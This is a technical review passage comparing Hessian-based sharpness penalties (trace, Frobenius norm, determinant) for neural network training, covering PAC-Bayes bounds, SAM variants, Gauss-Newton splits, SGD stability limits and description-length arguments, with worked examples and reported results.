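Near a minimum, the average training loss under Q is about L(w) + ½σ²T, where T is the trace of the loss Hessian. With β = ½, and leaving out the log term, the right-hand side becomes

2 × [L(w) + ½σ²T + CD²/(2nσ²)].

More noise increases the trace term and reduces the complexity term, because wide noise makes the trained weights harder to tell apart from the pretrained ones. The two terms are equal at σ² = D√(C/(nT)), which is the best choice, and the right-hand side is then

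2 × [L(w) + D√(CT/n)].

A small trace helps because Q can then have wide noise without fitting the training data much worse. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) uses the same approximation to argue that an optimiser that reduces the trace should also reduce the bound.

There is a gap in this short derivation, because the prior may not depend on the training data, yet the best σ depends on T and D. Foret and colleagues deal with this by proving the bound for a whole list of prior variances at once and sharing the allowed failure probability δ among them. Zhang and colleagues replace T and D with limits fixed in advance. They also expand the left-hand side, where the average test loss under Q equals the test loss at w plus ½σ² times the trace of the test-loss Hessian. If the test and training traces are close, most of the trace term cancels and the factor of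 2 can shrink to 1 + ε for a small ε. Their theorem then bounds the test loss by

(1 + ε) × [L(w) + √(Cαr²/n)]

plus smaller terms. Here r is the largest distance allowed, and α is the largest trace for any single example at any allowed weights.

So α is not the trace at the trained weights, and a penalty that lowers that trace may leave α unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replace α with measured traces and report that the bound then matches the scale of the observed gaps. They acknowledge that the theory can distinguish two training methods only after someone has measured the traces. The assumption that training and test traces are close is also doubtful in some settings. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *CR-SAM*, found test-set traces up to 50 times the training-set values while training image classifiers with SAM.

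The trace also appears in the bound only multiplied by D, the distance from the starting point. Halving the trace lowers D√(CT/n) by 29 per cent if D stays the same, but the term rises if D grows by more than a factor of √2. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) trains networks directly on a bound of this kind, so it needs weight decay as well as the noise that penalises the trace.

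### Trace penalties in practice

*A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early explicit penalty that lowered the trace layer by layer. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (Liu, Yu and Lin, 2022) adds a multiple of tr(H) to the loss and estimates the trace with Hutchinson's method. A faster version sets each entry of the random vector to +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and also skips whole layers at random. With this version, training took 1.2 times as long as the baseline for p = 0.01 and 1.3 times as long for p = 0.05. The description implies that the method keeps each layer with a probability of only 0.01. If so, a 20-layer network receives no penalty in about four steps out of five, which would explain the small increase in training time.

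On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 94.00 to between 95.37 and 95.59 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it raised the accuracy of a larger network, WRN-28-10, from 74.61 to 80.31 per cent. These gains look less impressive because Wu and colleagues trained the same two architectures with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and reached 95.29 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 81.84 per cent on CIFAR-100, where they did better than the penalised network. The improvements in language modelling were small. One recurrent network's test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 95.65 to 94.86.

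Liu and colleagues also argue that a smaller trace makes minima less stable, so that training can escape from poor ones. This is hard to accept. With a tiny step size, weights near a minimum return to it whether the Hessian eigenvalue λ is 0.1 or 10, though at different speeds. With a finite step size η, gradient descent multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the weights escape when λ exceeds 2/η, and reducing the curvature makes escape harder.

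The evidence for noise stability optimisation, the paired-perturbation method of Zhang and colleagues, is more direct because they measured the trace as well as the accuracy. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on six image datasets, giving their method and SAM each twice as much computation as SGD.

| Dataset | Trace: SGD | Trace: SAM | Trace: paired noise | Accuracy: SGD | Accuracy: SAM | Accuracy: paired noise |
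|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 | 2,429 | 1,728 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 | 9,227 | 5,244 | 82.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,471 | 4,499 | 3,678 | 60.5% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,674 | 3,285 | 2,958 | 80.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Indoor scenes | 3,629 | 3,159 | 2,737 | 76.7% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| Retinal disease | 28,607 | 15,444 | 10,970 | 62.2% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

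Paired noise gave the smallest trace on every dataset and the highest accuracy on five of them. On Caltech-256, plain SGD had the highest accuracy by almost two points despite having the largest trace. The retinal test set has only 250 images, so paired noise's two-point lead over SAM there amounts to five images. Smaller traces also went with higher accuracy when the language model GPT-2 was fine-tuned on a set of common-sense questions. SGD reached 27.7 per cent accuracy with a trace of 372, SAM reached 32.7 per cent with 288, and paired noise reached 39.2 per cent with 208.

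Two further results complicate the case for penalising the trace. When Zhang and colleagues increased SAM's perturbation radius from 0.02 to 0.05, the trace fell from 3,159 to 3,028, but accuracy also fell, from 76.6 to 73.8 per cent. Unpaired noise added only 0.3 to 0.6 points to SGD's accuracy on three datasets, whereas paired noise added 1.4 to 4.9. Both methods minimise the same averaged loss, so they have the same explicit bias. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from the gradient term, which pairing removes. Even when the unpaired method used two independent perturbations per step, which matched the paired method's computation, the paired method was 3.6 per cent more accurate on average and ended with a trace 10.6 per cent smaller.

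CR-SAM, the method of Wu and colleagues, combines SAM with a penalty based on a normalised trace, tr(H)/‖∇L‖. They introduced it after observing that the ordinary trace fell late in SAM training, while SAM's single uphill step became a worse approximation to the steepest perturbation. The fall seemed to them to reflect shrinking gradients rather than a simpler loss surface. Minimising the ratio directly would reward large gradients, so the penalty they chose is

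α log tr(H) + β log ‖∇L‖, with α > β > 0.

With this penalty, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 80.76 per cent, from 79.81 per cent with SAM, and the trace on the test set fell from about 14,200 to 8,000. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.48 to 77.64 per cent.

CR-SAM is weak evidence for penalising the trace itself because, to save computation, it penalises curvature only along the gradient instead of averaging over random directions. Its formula also breaks down on the zero-loss manifold, where the gradient is zero and log ‖∇L‖ is minus infinity. Every perfect fit with a positive trace would then have a penalty of minus infinity, so the exact objective would be the same for all of them.

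### When positive and negative curvature cancel

The main objection to the trace is that it adds eigenvalues with their signs. For the loss

L = ½(x₁² − x₂²),

the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 everywhere, so the trace is zero everywhere, even though the loss is curved in every direction except the two diagonals. Multiplying the loss by a thousand does not change the trace. Nor does a larger perturbation radius reveal the curvature, because the rise in x₁ and the fall in x₂ cancel exactly under Gaussian noise of any size. The Frobenius norm of this Hessian is √2.

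A trace penalty pushes every eigenvalue down equally, whatever its sign, so it makes negative eigenvalues more negative. An optimiser could therefore reduce the penalty without making any direction flatter.

The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, because a small step along the eigenvector of one would lower the loss. When no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is zero only if all of them are zero, and it is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue or the Frobenius norm. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, accordingly describe the trace as a valid indicator of sharpness where the Hessian is positive definite. The argument also holds when some eigenvalues are zero, so it covers the zero-loss manifold.

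At a minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones in the trace. But a penalty acts from the first step, when the weights are far from any minimum, and training of large language models typically stops well short of a perfect fit. Whether cancellation matters in these cases depends on where the negative curvature comes from.

### The Gauss-Newton part and the remainder

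Let z be the network's outputs for one example and J the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights. The loss depends on the weights only through z, so the chain rule splits the Hessian for that example in two:

H = JᵀH_zJ + Σ (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k.

H_z is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term, the Gauss-Newton part, contains only first derivatives of the network. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The remainder contains the network's second derivatives, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to an output. It can have eigenvalues of both signs, and for these convex losses all the negative curvature comes from it.

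For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has rows (2b², 2ab) and (2ab, 2a²). The remainder has zeros on the diagonal and 2(ab − 1) in both off-diagonal entries. At a = b = 0, the Gauss-Newton part is zero and the remainder has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle of the kind in the objection. The remainder is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

The same happens with squared error in general. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for a loss of half the sum of squared residuals (output minus label). If no residual's second-derivative matrix has a norm above M, the Hessian differs from its Gauss-Newton part by at most M times the sum of the absolute residuals. At a perfect fit the difference is zero, and the trace of the Hessian is the sum of the squared entries of J. With cross-entropy and ordinary labels,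 a perfect fit would require infinite outputs, so the difference disappears only in the limit.

### Penalising only the Gauss-Newton trace

In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) tested whether the part of the Hessian outside the Gauss-Newton part affects training. They compared three penalties of adjustable strength. The first was ordinary weight noise, which penalises the trace of the whole Hessian along with higher-order terms. The second penalised only the Hessian trace, estimated with Hutchinson's method, and the third penalised only the trace of the Gauss-Newton part.

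For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton trace tr(JᵀH_zJ) is easy to estimate. It equals the average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters when the label is drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. This works because the gradient with respect to the outputs is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the drawn label, which has mean zero and covariance H_z.

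The networks were a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and results were averages over five runs. The Gauss-Newton penalty consistently improved test accuracy more than weight noise or the full Hessian trace penalty. On ImageNet it gained 1.6 per cent, while the other two gave little improvement. Using two random draws instead of one to estimate the Hessian trace made no difference.

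Dauphin and colleagues attribute this to the remainder's role in learning. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so within a region of weight space where the same units stay active, a network's outputs are linear in the weights of any one layer. The Gauss-Newton part describes the loss within such a region. The remainder carries information about moving to a region where different units are active, and so about learning new features. They argue that penalising the remainder reduces its influence on training. The gradient of the Gauss-Newton trace contains the network's second derivatives, so penalising that trace uses the remainder's information in the updates without penalising the remainder.

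Dauphin and colleagues support the second half of this account with an experiment on gradient penalties, which add a multiple of ‖∇L‖ to the loss and whose updates contain the product of the Hessian and the gradient. Such a penalty improved networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and harmed networks with ReLU units, although both kinds reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without it. The researchers then changed only the second derivative that the software used. ReLU networks nearly matched GELU networks when given an artificial second derivative, and GELU networks did as badly as ReLU networks when their second derivative was set to zero. Since the networks' outputs and first derivatives were unchanged, the second derivatives in the update must have caused the difference.

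The claim that penalising the remainder is harmful has less support. The penalty includes the remainder's trace, which can be negative, so minimising the penalty can make that trace more negative without making the remainder smaller. The cancellation objection would then be another explanation for the poor results. In a plain ReLU network without normalisation layers, the output is also piecewise linear in each weight, so the remainder has a zero diagonal almost everywhere and the two traces are equal. Exact penalties on them would be identical, and any difference in accuracy would come from the estimators. The traces need not be equal in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, but estimation noise may still explain part of the difference in accuracy.

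These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who improved accuracy using paired noise, which penalises the full trace. Pairing removes the noise from the gradient term, but that noise cannot explain why the full-trace penalty failed on ImageNet, because Hutchinson's estimator has no gradient term either. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned pretrained networks on small datasets. Another is that paired noise averages the curvature over a finite distance, so it picks up boundaries between regions, which a second derivative at a single point misses. Dauphin and colleagues give a similar reason for SAM's success with ReLU networks.

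### Two ways to shrink the Gauss-Newton trace

Restricting the penalty to the Gauss-Newton part, JᵀH_zJ, removes the problem of signs, but a network can also shrink this term for a reason unrelated to flatness, by becoming more confident while its outputs remain just as sensitive to the weights. For a two-class problem with a single output, H_z is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

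*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* identifies this as the reason why SAM fails in language modelling. Its remedy, Functional-SAM, uses the perturbed weights only to compute J and takes the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs at the original weights. A "preconditioned" version also scales the perturbation to match the optimiser, AdamW, which uses a different step size for each weight. The results for the model with 23.9 million weights were:

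| Method | Validation loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Gauss-Newton trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 | 4,745 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 | 3,231 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 | 3,098 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 | 2,504 |

Omae and colleagues consider the largest eigenvalue more important for generalisation than the trace. Among the four methods compared here, SAM had by far the lowest value for the largest eigenvalue but the worst validation loss, while the method with the smallest trace had the best loss. The trace does not rank all four correctly, though, because AdamW had a much larger trace than SAM and a better loss. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, preconditioned Functional-SAM lowered the validation loss from 2.63 to 2.61, with twice the computation per step.

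The Gauss-Newton part accounted for 93 to 97 per cent of the trace in these models, although none was close to a perfect fit. Cancellation between the two parts was therefore not a serious problem. The remainder had a small trace, but it could still have large positive and negative eigenvalues that cancel each other.

### Low loss and negative curvature together

A low loss does not guarantee that the Gauss-Newton part is an accurate substitute for the Hessian. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1.01, the loss is 0.0004. The Gauss-Newton part has eigenvalues of about 4.08 and 0, while the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 4.12 and −0.04. The error is small compared with 4, but the Gauss-Newton part contributes nothing in the flat direction, so the remainder alone determines the sign of the curvature there.

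Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, prove a general result for squared error plus a ridge term, which is ½μ times the squared distance from a chosen centre. The ridge term adds curvature μ in every direction, including the flat ones. They split the Hessian into a Gauss-Newton part and a remainder, and define the relative error as the largest ratio, over all directions, of the remainder's curvature to the Gauss-Newton curvature plus μ. They assume that the network is smooth and that the surface of perfect fits is curved by a similar amount throughout a neighbourhood. Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently small μ, minimisers exist and all have a relative error below (1 + √2)/8, or about 0.30. However, the set of points where the objective is below a threshold proportional to μ contains both these minimisers and a point where the relative error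 is at least 15/8 and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

This supports the defence of the trace at minimisers but limits it elsewhere. The second point is not stationary, so gradient descent would not stop there, but a penalty could act on the negative curvature there as the weights passed through. That curvature is comparable in size to μ and would hardly change the trace if it occurred in only one direction. But a large network may have hundreds of thousands of flat directions, and the trace sums the curvature over all of them. The theorem guarantees only that at least one direction has negative curvature.

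## The case for penalising the Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm of the loss Hessian H is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so negative curvature adds to it as much as positive curvature does. Tahmasebi and colleagues use the saddle ½(x₁² − x₂²), whose Hessian has zero trace, to argue that the Frobenius norm is a more meaningful measure than the trace when the loss is not convex. A penalty on the squared norm lowers positive eigenvalues and raises negative ones. However, it also slows gradient descent's escape from saddles, because it flattens the directions of negative curvature along which gradient descent leaves them.

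At a perfect fit the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the argument from signs does not apply. The case for the norm then rests on squaring, which gives large eigenvalues more weight. Suppose a network has ten eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.001. Each group contributes 1,000 to the trace, so training could halve the trace by reducing the million small eigenvalues to zero without changing the ten large ones. The ten large eigenvalues contribute 100,000 to the squared Frobenius norm, and the million small ones contribute 1.

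The trace and the Frobenius norm can also rank minima differently in very small examples. Gong and Li (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting*, constructed a two-weight loss with two minima, both at zero loss. The eigenvalues are 2.4 and 0.4 at the first minimum, and 2 and 0.8 at the second. The trace is 2.8 at both, but the Frobenius norm is 2.43 at the first and 2.15 at the second. The curvature in the sharpest direction is a fifth higher at the first minimum than at the second.

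### The spread of the loss under random noise

Let v be a vector of independent standard Gaussians. At a minimum, the perturbation ρv raises the loss by about ρ²q, where q = ½vᵀHv. By the calculation for Hutchinson's estimator, vᵀHv has variance 2‖H‖², where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, so

Var(q) = ½‖H‖².

The Frobenius norm depends on each eigenvalue only through its square, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel. The trace measures how much random noise raises the loss on average, while the Frobenius norm measures how much that rise varies between perturbations. On the saddle, for example, q has mean 0 and variance 1.

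Some of this variation comes from the length of v rather than its direction. If all d eigenvalues equal 5, the loss rises equally fast in every direction, yet the variance of q is 12.5d because some Gaussian vectors are longer than others. Drawing v uniformly from the sphere of vectors of length 1 removes this effect. The variance of q is then s²/(2(d + 2)), where s² is the variance of the eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever all the eigenvalues are equal, however large they are. Switching from Gaussian to spherical sampling therefore replaces the Frobenius norm with a measure of how much the eigenvalues differ, whereas it only changes the trace by a constant factor.

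The difference matters less in large networks. The squared Frobenius norm equals ds² plus tr(H)²/d, and spherical sampling misses only the second term. In the 23.9-million-weight language model that AdamW trained to a trace of 4,898, the second term is about 1, while the largest eigenvalue alone adds about 113 to the squared norm.

### Frob-SAM

Frob-SAM, the training method that Tahmasebi and colleagues built on the variance identity, adds the penalty

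(2/ρ²) Var[L(w + ρv)],

which is about ρ²‖H‖² at a minimum. The gradient of a variance is twice the covariance between the random quantity and its own gradient, so the update direction is

∇L(w) + (4/ρ²) Cov[L(w + ρv), ∇L(w + ρv)].

With two perturbations v₁ and v₂, the fewest that can show any variation, Frob-SAM's unbiased estimate of the direction simplifies to

∇L(w) + (2/ρ²)(L₁ − L₂)(∇L₁ − ∇L₂),

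where L₁ and L₂ are the losses at w + ρv₁ and w + ρv₂. If L₁ is larger, the second term moves the weights so as to lower L₁ relative to L₂, which evens out the loss around w.

Two samples give a very noisy estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated variance is at least 1.4 to 2.8 times the true variance, and it is largest when a single eigenvalue dominates. The method therefore relies on errors averaging out over many steps.

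With small batches, Frob-SAM penalises differences in curvature between batches as well as the curvature of the average loss. Each batch has its own Hessian, and the average squared norm of these Hessians exceeds ‖H‖² by their average squared distance from H. In the two-example network from the case for the trace, this excess doubles the squared norm.

### Away from a minimum, mostly a gradient penalty

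The variance identity assumes that the gradient is zero. Elsewhere, the gradient adds ‖∇L‖²/ρ² to the variance of the scaled loss change, just as it adds noise to a trace estimate made from loss differences. Multiplying the total by 2ρ² gives the full penalty, up to higher-order terms:

2‖∇L‖² + ρ²‖H‖².

Reducing ρ weakens only the curvature term. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has a loss of 0.044 at a = b = 1.1. With ρ = 0.01, the gradient term there is 0.85 and the curvature term is 0.0028, so the gradient term makes up 99.7 per cent of the penalty.

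Suppose that the loss is quadratic and that each weight differs from its value at a minimum by an independent random error with standard deviation e. The average of ‖∇L‖² is then e²‖H‖², so the curvature term is larger only when e is below about 0.7ρ. This means the weights must already be closer to the minimum than the distance the perturbations move them.

In their experiments on image classifiers, Tahmasebi and colleagues used ρ = 0.005 or 0.01 and multiplied the penalty by a weight between 0.0001 and 0.1. For CIFAR-10 they chose 0.005 for both the weight and ρ. If that weight multiplies the whole penalty, the objective adds

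0.01‖∇L‖² + 0.000000125‖H‖².

Even with a Frobenius norm of 100, the gradient term is larger whenever the gradient is longer than about 0.35.

A formula that Gong and Li derived for a different objective confirms the calculation. Their objective is

(1/t) log E[exp(t L(w + ρv))],

which tends to the average loss under noise as t goes to 0 and gives more weight to the worst perturbations as t grows. For Gaussian v, their formula for the added penalty, expanded to first order in t, is

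½ρ²tr(H) + (tρ²/4)(2‖∇L‖² + ρ²‖H‖²).

The bracketed term equals the Frob-SAM penalty, so for small t the tilted objective combines it with a trace penalty. In Gong and Li's example with two minima of equal trace, their method reached the one with the smaller Frobenius norm, while gradient descent and a method that minimises the average loss reached the other. Larger values of t bring in higher powers of the eigenvalues, so this result does not isolate the effect of the Frobenius norm.

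A gradient penalty may be useful in itself. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Drucker and Le Cun's work in the early 1990s and cites evidence that it steers training towards flatter regions. The gradient of 2‖∇L‖² is 4H∇L, so the penalty responds to curvature only along the current gradient. An improvement from Frob-SAM could therefore come from the gradient penalty rather than from the Frobenius norm. Paired perturbations, which cancel the gradient terms, would separate the two effects, but each step would need five gradients instead of three.

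Tahmasebi and colleagues checked that Frob-SAM lowers the Frobenius norm. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the MNIST images of handwritten digits for 20 epochs at several penalty strengths. They used ρ = 0.01 and two perturbations per step. The norm fell throughout training, stronger penalties gave lower norms as intended, and every run reached more than 94 per cent test accuracy. A plain gradient penalty might have produced the same ordering, but they did not include one in the check.

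### Which minima stochastic gradient descent can stay in

The Frobenius norm also matters in training without a sharpness penalty. Wu, Wang and Su (2022) prove in *The alignment property of SGD noise* that SGD cannot stay at a perfect fit where the Hessian's Frobenius norm is too large for the learning rate η and the batch size B.

Their argument concerns squared error and uses a quadratic approximation of the loss around the fit. A fit is linearly stable if, after a small displacement, the expected loss never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. Gradient descent on the full training set requires only that no eigenvalue exceed 2/η. SGD must also cope with the noise from using a different batch at each step:

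1. Let Σ/B be the covariance of the noise in the gradient. This noise raises the expected loss by (η²/2B) tr(HΣ) in one step.
2. Each example's gradient is its residual times the gradient of the network's output. If the size of the residual is unrelated to the output gradient, Σ is approximately 2L·H. The noise grows with the loss and is strongest in steep directions.
3. Substituting this for Σ gives a rise of (η²/B)‖H‖²L. The rest of the expected loss after the step cannot be negative, so the loss grows at every step if η²‖H‖²/B exceeds 1.

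Stability therefore requires

‖H‖ ≤ √B/η.

The Hessian appears squared because it determines both the direction of the noise and how much the noise raises the loss. If the noise had the same total variance but were equally strong in every direction, the same argument would instead limit the trace to √(dB)/η.

Real noise only approximately matches step 2. Wu, Wang and Su define an alignment factor that equals 1 when the match is exact. If this factor is at least A, the limit becomes √(B/A)/η. They prove that the factor stays above a positive constant for certain linear and random-feature models. They measured values between about 1.0 and 1.05 in convolutional networks whose sizes differed by more than a hundredfold.

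In the two-example network, whose examples have Hessians with diagonal entries (4, 0) and (0, 4), the limit is exact. Here A is 0.5 and ‖H‖ is 2.83, so the formula gives a limit of 0.5, the learning rate above which SGD becomes unstable. Full gradient descent remains stable up to 1. At η = 0.6, for example, full gradient descent multiplies the error in each weight by −0.2 and converges quickly. SGD with one example per step multiplies one weight's error by −1.4 and leaves the other unchanged, so the expected loss grows by 48 per cent per step.

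Above the limit, SGD escapes exponentially fast. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and A = 1, the largest permitted norm is 113. At a minimum with a norm of 200, the expected loss at least triples with every step, so it would grow from one millionth to 1 in about 12 steps if the quadratic approximation held that far. To test this, Wu, Wang and Su used gradient descent to find sharp minima and then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. In their small-scale tests, every model reached a region of high loss within ten steps. The Frobenius norm at the end of training in these tests hardly changed as the networks grew, while the trace increased considerably. They also trained larger image networks on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, and the final norms of some, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, were close to the limit.

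The theorem sets an upper limit on the Frobenius norm, but it does not imply that SGD favours minima with smaller norms below that limit. The limit rises with batch size, increasing eightfold from 128 to 8,192 examples per batch at the same learning rate. An explicit penalty on the norm could in principle compensate. However, Wu, Wang and Su list the connection between the Frobenius norm and generalisation as an open question, so the penalty might not improve predictions on new data.

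### Bounding the largest eigenvalue

No single squared eigenvalue can exceed the sum of them all, so the largest eigenvalue is at most ‖H‖. A bound that Wolkowicz and Styan published in 1980 improves on this by also using the trace. If m = tr(H)/d is the mean eigenvalue and s² = ‖H‖²/d − m² is the variance of the eigenvalues, every eigenvalue lies between

m − √(d − 1) s and m + √(d − 1) s.

Omae and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to Samuelson's inequality, which limits how far one number in a list can be from the mean. If one eigenvalue differs from the mean by δ, the other d − 1 deviations add up to −δ, so their squares total at least δ²/(d − 1). The sum of all the squared deviations, ds², is therefore at least δ²d/(d − 1), which gives δ ≤ √(d − 1) s.

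For the eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, the upper limit on the largest eigenvalue is 2.15, compared with a Frobenius norm of 2.24. The limit never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the two are almost equal in a large network, where the mean eigenvalue is tiny. Both can be much larger than the largest eigenvalue. If 100 eigenvalues equal 10 and millions of others are zero, the limit is close to 100, ten times the largest eigenvalue.

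Omae and colleagues derived an exact formula for the upper limit in two-class networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss. Their follow-up paper, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, derives the formula's gradient and uses it in Hessian Spectral Range (HSR) regularisation, which trains networks by minimising a weighted sum of the loss and the upper limit. In 100 randomly generated networks, the part of the gradient that reduces the spread of the eigenvalues was typically larger than the part that reduces their mean. Minimising the limit alone lowered the largest eigenvalue towards zero and raised the smallest towards zero.

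In their main experiment, the researchers trained networks with 13 weights on 50 points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. Gradient descent from 3,000 random starting points produced 1,124 distinct end points. They selected the 113 with the highest upper limits and the 113 with the lowest, then trained again from the same starting points with HSR, with a trace penalty, or with adaptive SAM (a variant of SAM that allows for the scale of the weights). Each run penalised sharpness for the first 5,000 steps, then used ordinary gradient descent for up to 5,000 more.

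From the starting points that had led to sharp minima, all three methods reduced the largest eigenvalue and improved test scores. HSR and adaptive SAM did better than the trace penalty on both measures. From the other starting points, HSR did no harm, while adaptive SAM sometimes stopped at points with clearly negative eigenvalues, including an evident saddle. HSR produced no clear saddle, which fits the claim that squaring discourages both positive and negative curvature.

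The comparison with ordinary gradient descent probably overstates the benefit of all three methods. The researchers chose the sharp cases because gradient descent had done poorly from those starting points, so almost any change to training would probably give a less extreme result. This selection does not explain HSR's advantage over the trace penalty, but both penalties had a weight of 0.01. Since they are on different scales, the trace penalty might have done better with another weight. HSR is limited to two-class networks with one hidden layer, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of training examples.

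HSR's gradient also shows that a network can lower a Frobenius penalty just by becoming more confident, as it can with the Gauss-Newton trace. A training example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as its predicted probability approaches the correct label. The Frobenius penalty can fall even more sharply than the trace penalty. For a single two-class example whose output stays equally sensitive to the weights, raising the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the Gauss-Newton trace by about 9 and the squared Frobenius norm by about 83.

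## The case for penalising the determinant

The trace and the Frobenius norm describe how the loss reacts to random noise. The determinant of the loss Hessian H describes how many weight settings around a minimum fit nearly as well as the minimum itself. Suppose that all d eigenvalues are positive and that the loss is quadratic nearby. If xᵢ is the displacement along the i-th eigenvector, the loss rises by less than ε wherever

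½(λ₁x₁² + … + λ_d x_d²) < ε.

These points fill an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/λᵢ), so its volume is

V_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det H),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Dividing the determinant by four doubles the volume.

With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 and ε = ½, the region is an ellipse with half-axes of 0.1 and 10. With two eigenvalues of 1, it is a circle of radius 1. Both regions have an area of π and both determinants are 1, but the traces are 100.01 and 2. Penalising the determinant therefore makes sense only if the area matters more than the steepness of the narrow direction.

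### Volume as description length

One argument for penalising the determinant comes from *Flat Minima*, which argues that a network overfits less when its weights take fewer bits to describe. If a weight ranges over an interval of length R and must be correct to within a width Δ, specifying it takes log₂(R/Δ) bits. Along an eigenvector the tolerated width shrinks as 1/√λ, so each direction takes ½log₂λ bits plus a constant, and all of them together take ½log₂(det H) bits plus a constant. Lowering an eigenvalue from 400 to 100 reduces the total by one bit, as does lowering one from 0.04 to 0.01.

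Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 algorithm penalised the number of bits without computing a determinant. It estimated the width of its box along each weight from the derivatives of the network's outputs. For each weight, the penalty includes half the logarithm of the sum of the squared output derivatives with respect to that weight. For squared error, these sums are proportional to the diagonal entries of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. The product of those entries is never smaller than the determinant of that part, and it can be positive when the determinant is zero. For example, whenever the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² fits perfectly, the product of the diagonal entries 2b² and 2a² is 4, while the determinant is 0.

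This term falls without limit as a weight loses its influence on the outputs, so the algorithm prunes such weights. In the noisy two-class experiment, it kept one hidden unit, with a weight of 30 or −30 from the relevant input, and effectively switched off the others. Weight decay would discourage weights of that size. The method's drawback is that it measures flatness using a box with sides parallel to the weight axes, which fits badly inside a tilted ellipsoid. Jia and Su (2019) object in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* that such boxes could greatly underestimate the flatness of overparameterised networks.

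### The Occam factor

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, derived the determinant from probability theory. A Bayesian compares models by their evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, averaged over its prior distribution for the weights. If the posterior distribution has a single sharp peak at weights w*, a Gaussian with the same height and curvature can stand in for it. This is the Laplace approximation, and it gives

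evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × P(w*) (2π)^(d/2) / √(det A),

where P is the prior density and A is the Hessian of minus the log posterior. Everything after the likelihood is the Occam factor. With a flat prior it is roughly the volume of weights that remain plausible after the data arrive, divided by the volume that was plausible before. For one weight with a prior range of 10 and a posterior width of 0.1, the factor is 0.01, so including this weight has to make the data a hundred times more likely to pay for itself. MacKay notes that the log evidence is also the length of an ideal message encoding the data, and sees no advantage in working with description lengths instead.

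MacKay ranked whole models, such as splines and polynomials. To rank the minima of a single network in this way, one has to treat each minimum and its surroundings as a separate model. A also includes the curvature of the prior. If L is the average negative log-likelihood of n examples and the prior is Gaussian with variance s², then A = nH + I/s², where I is the identity matrix. At a minimum of L, every eigenvalue of A is therefore at least 1/s², even if some eigenvalues of H are zero.

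### Measuring the volumes of trained networks

Some researchers suspect that training itself favours large volumes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) calls this the volume hypothesis and estimates the chance that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land in the region around a trained network where its predictions barely change. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

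Scherlis and Belrose then compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, whose training objective also rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended in a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its region was larger than the ordinary network's. It became smaller at around step 30,000, when the two networks' validation losses also diverged. They acknowledge that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

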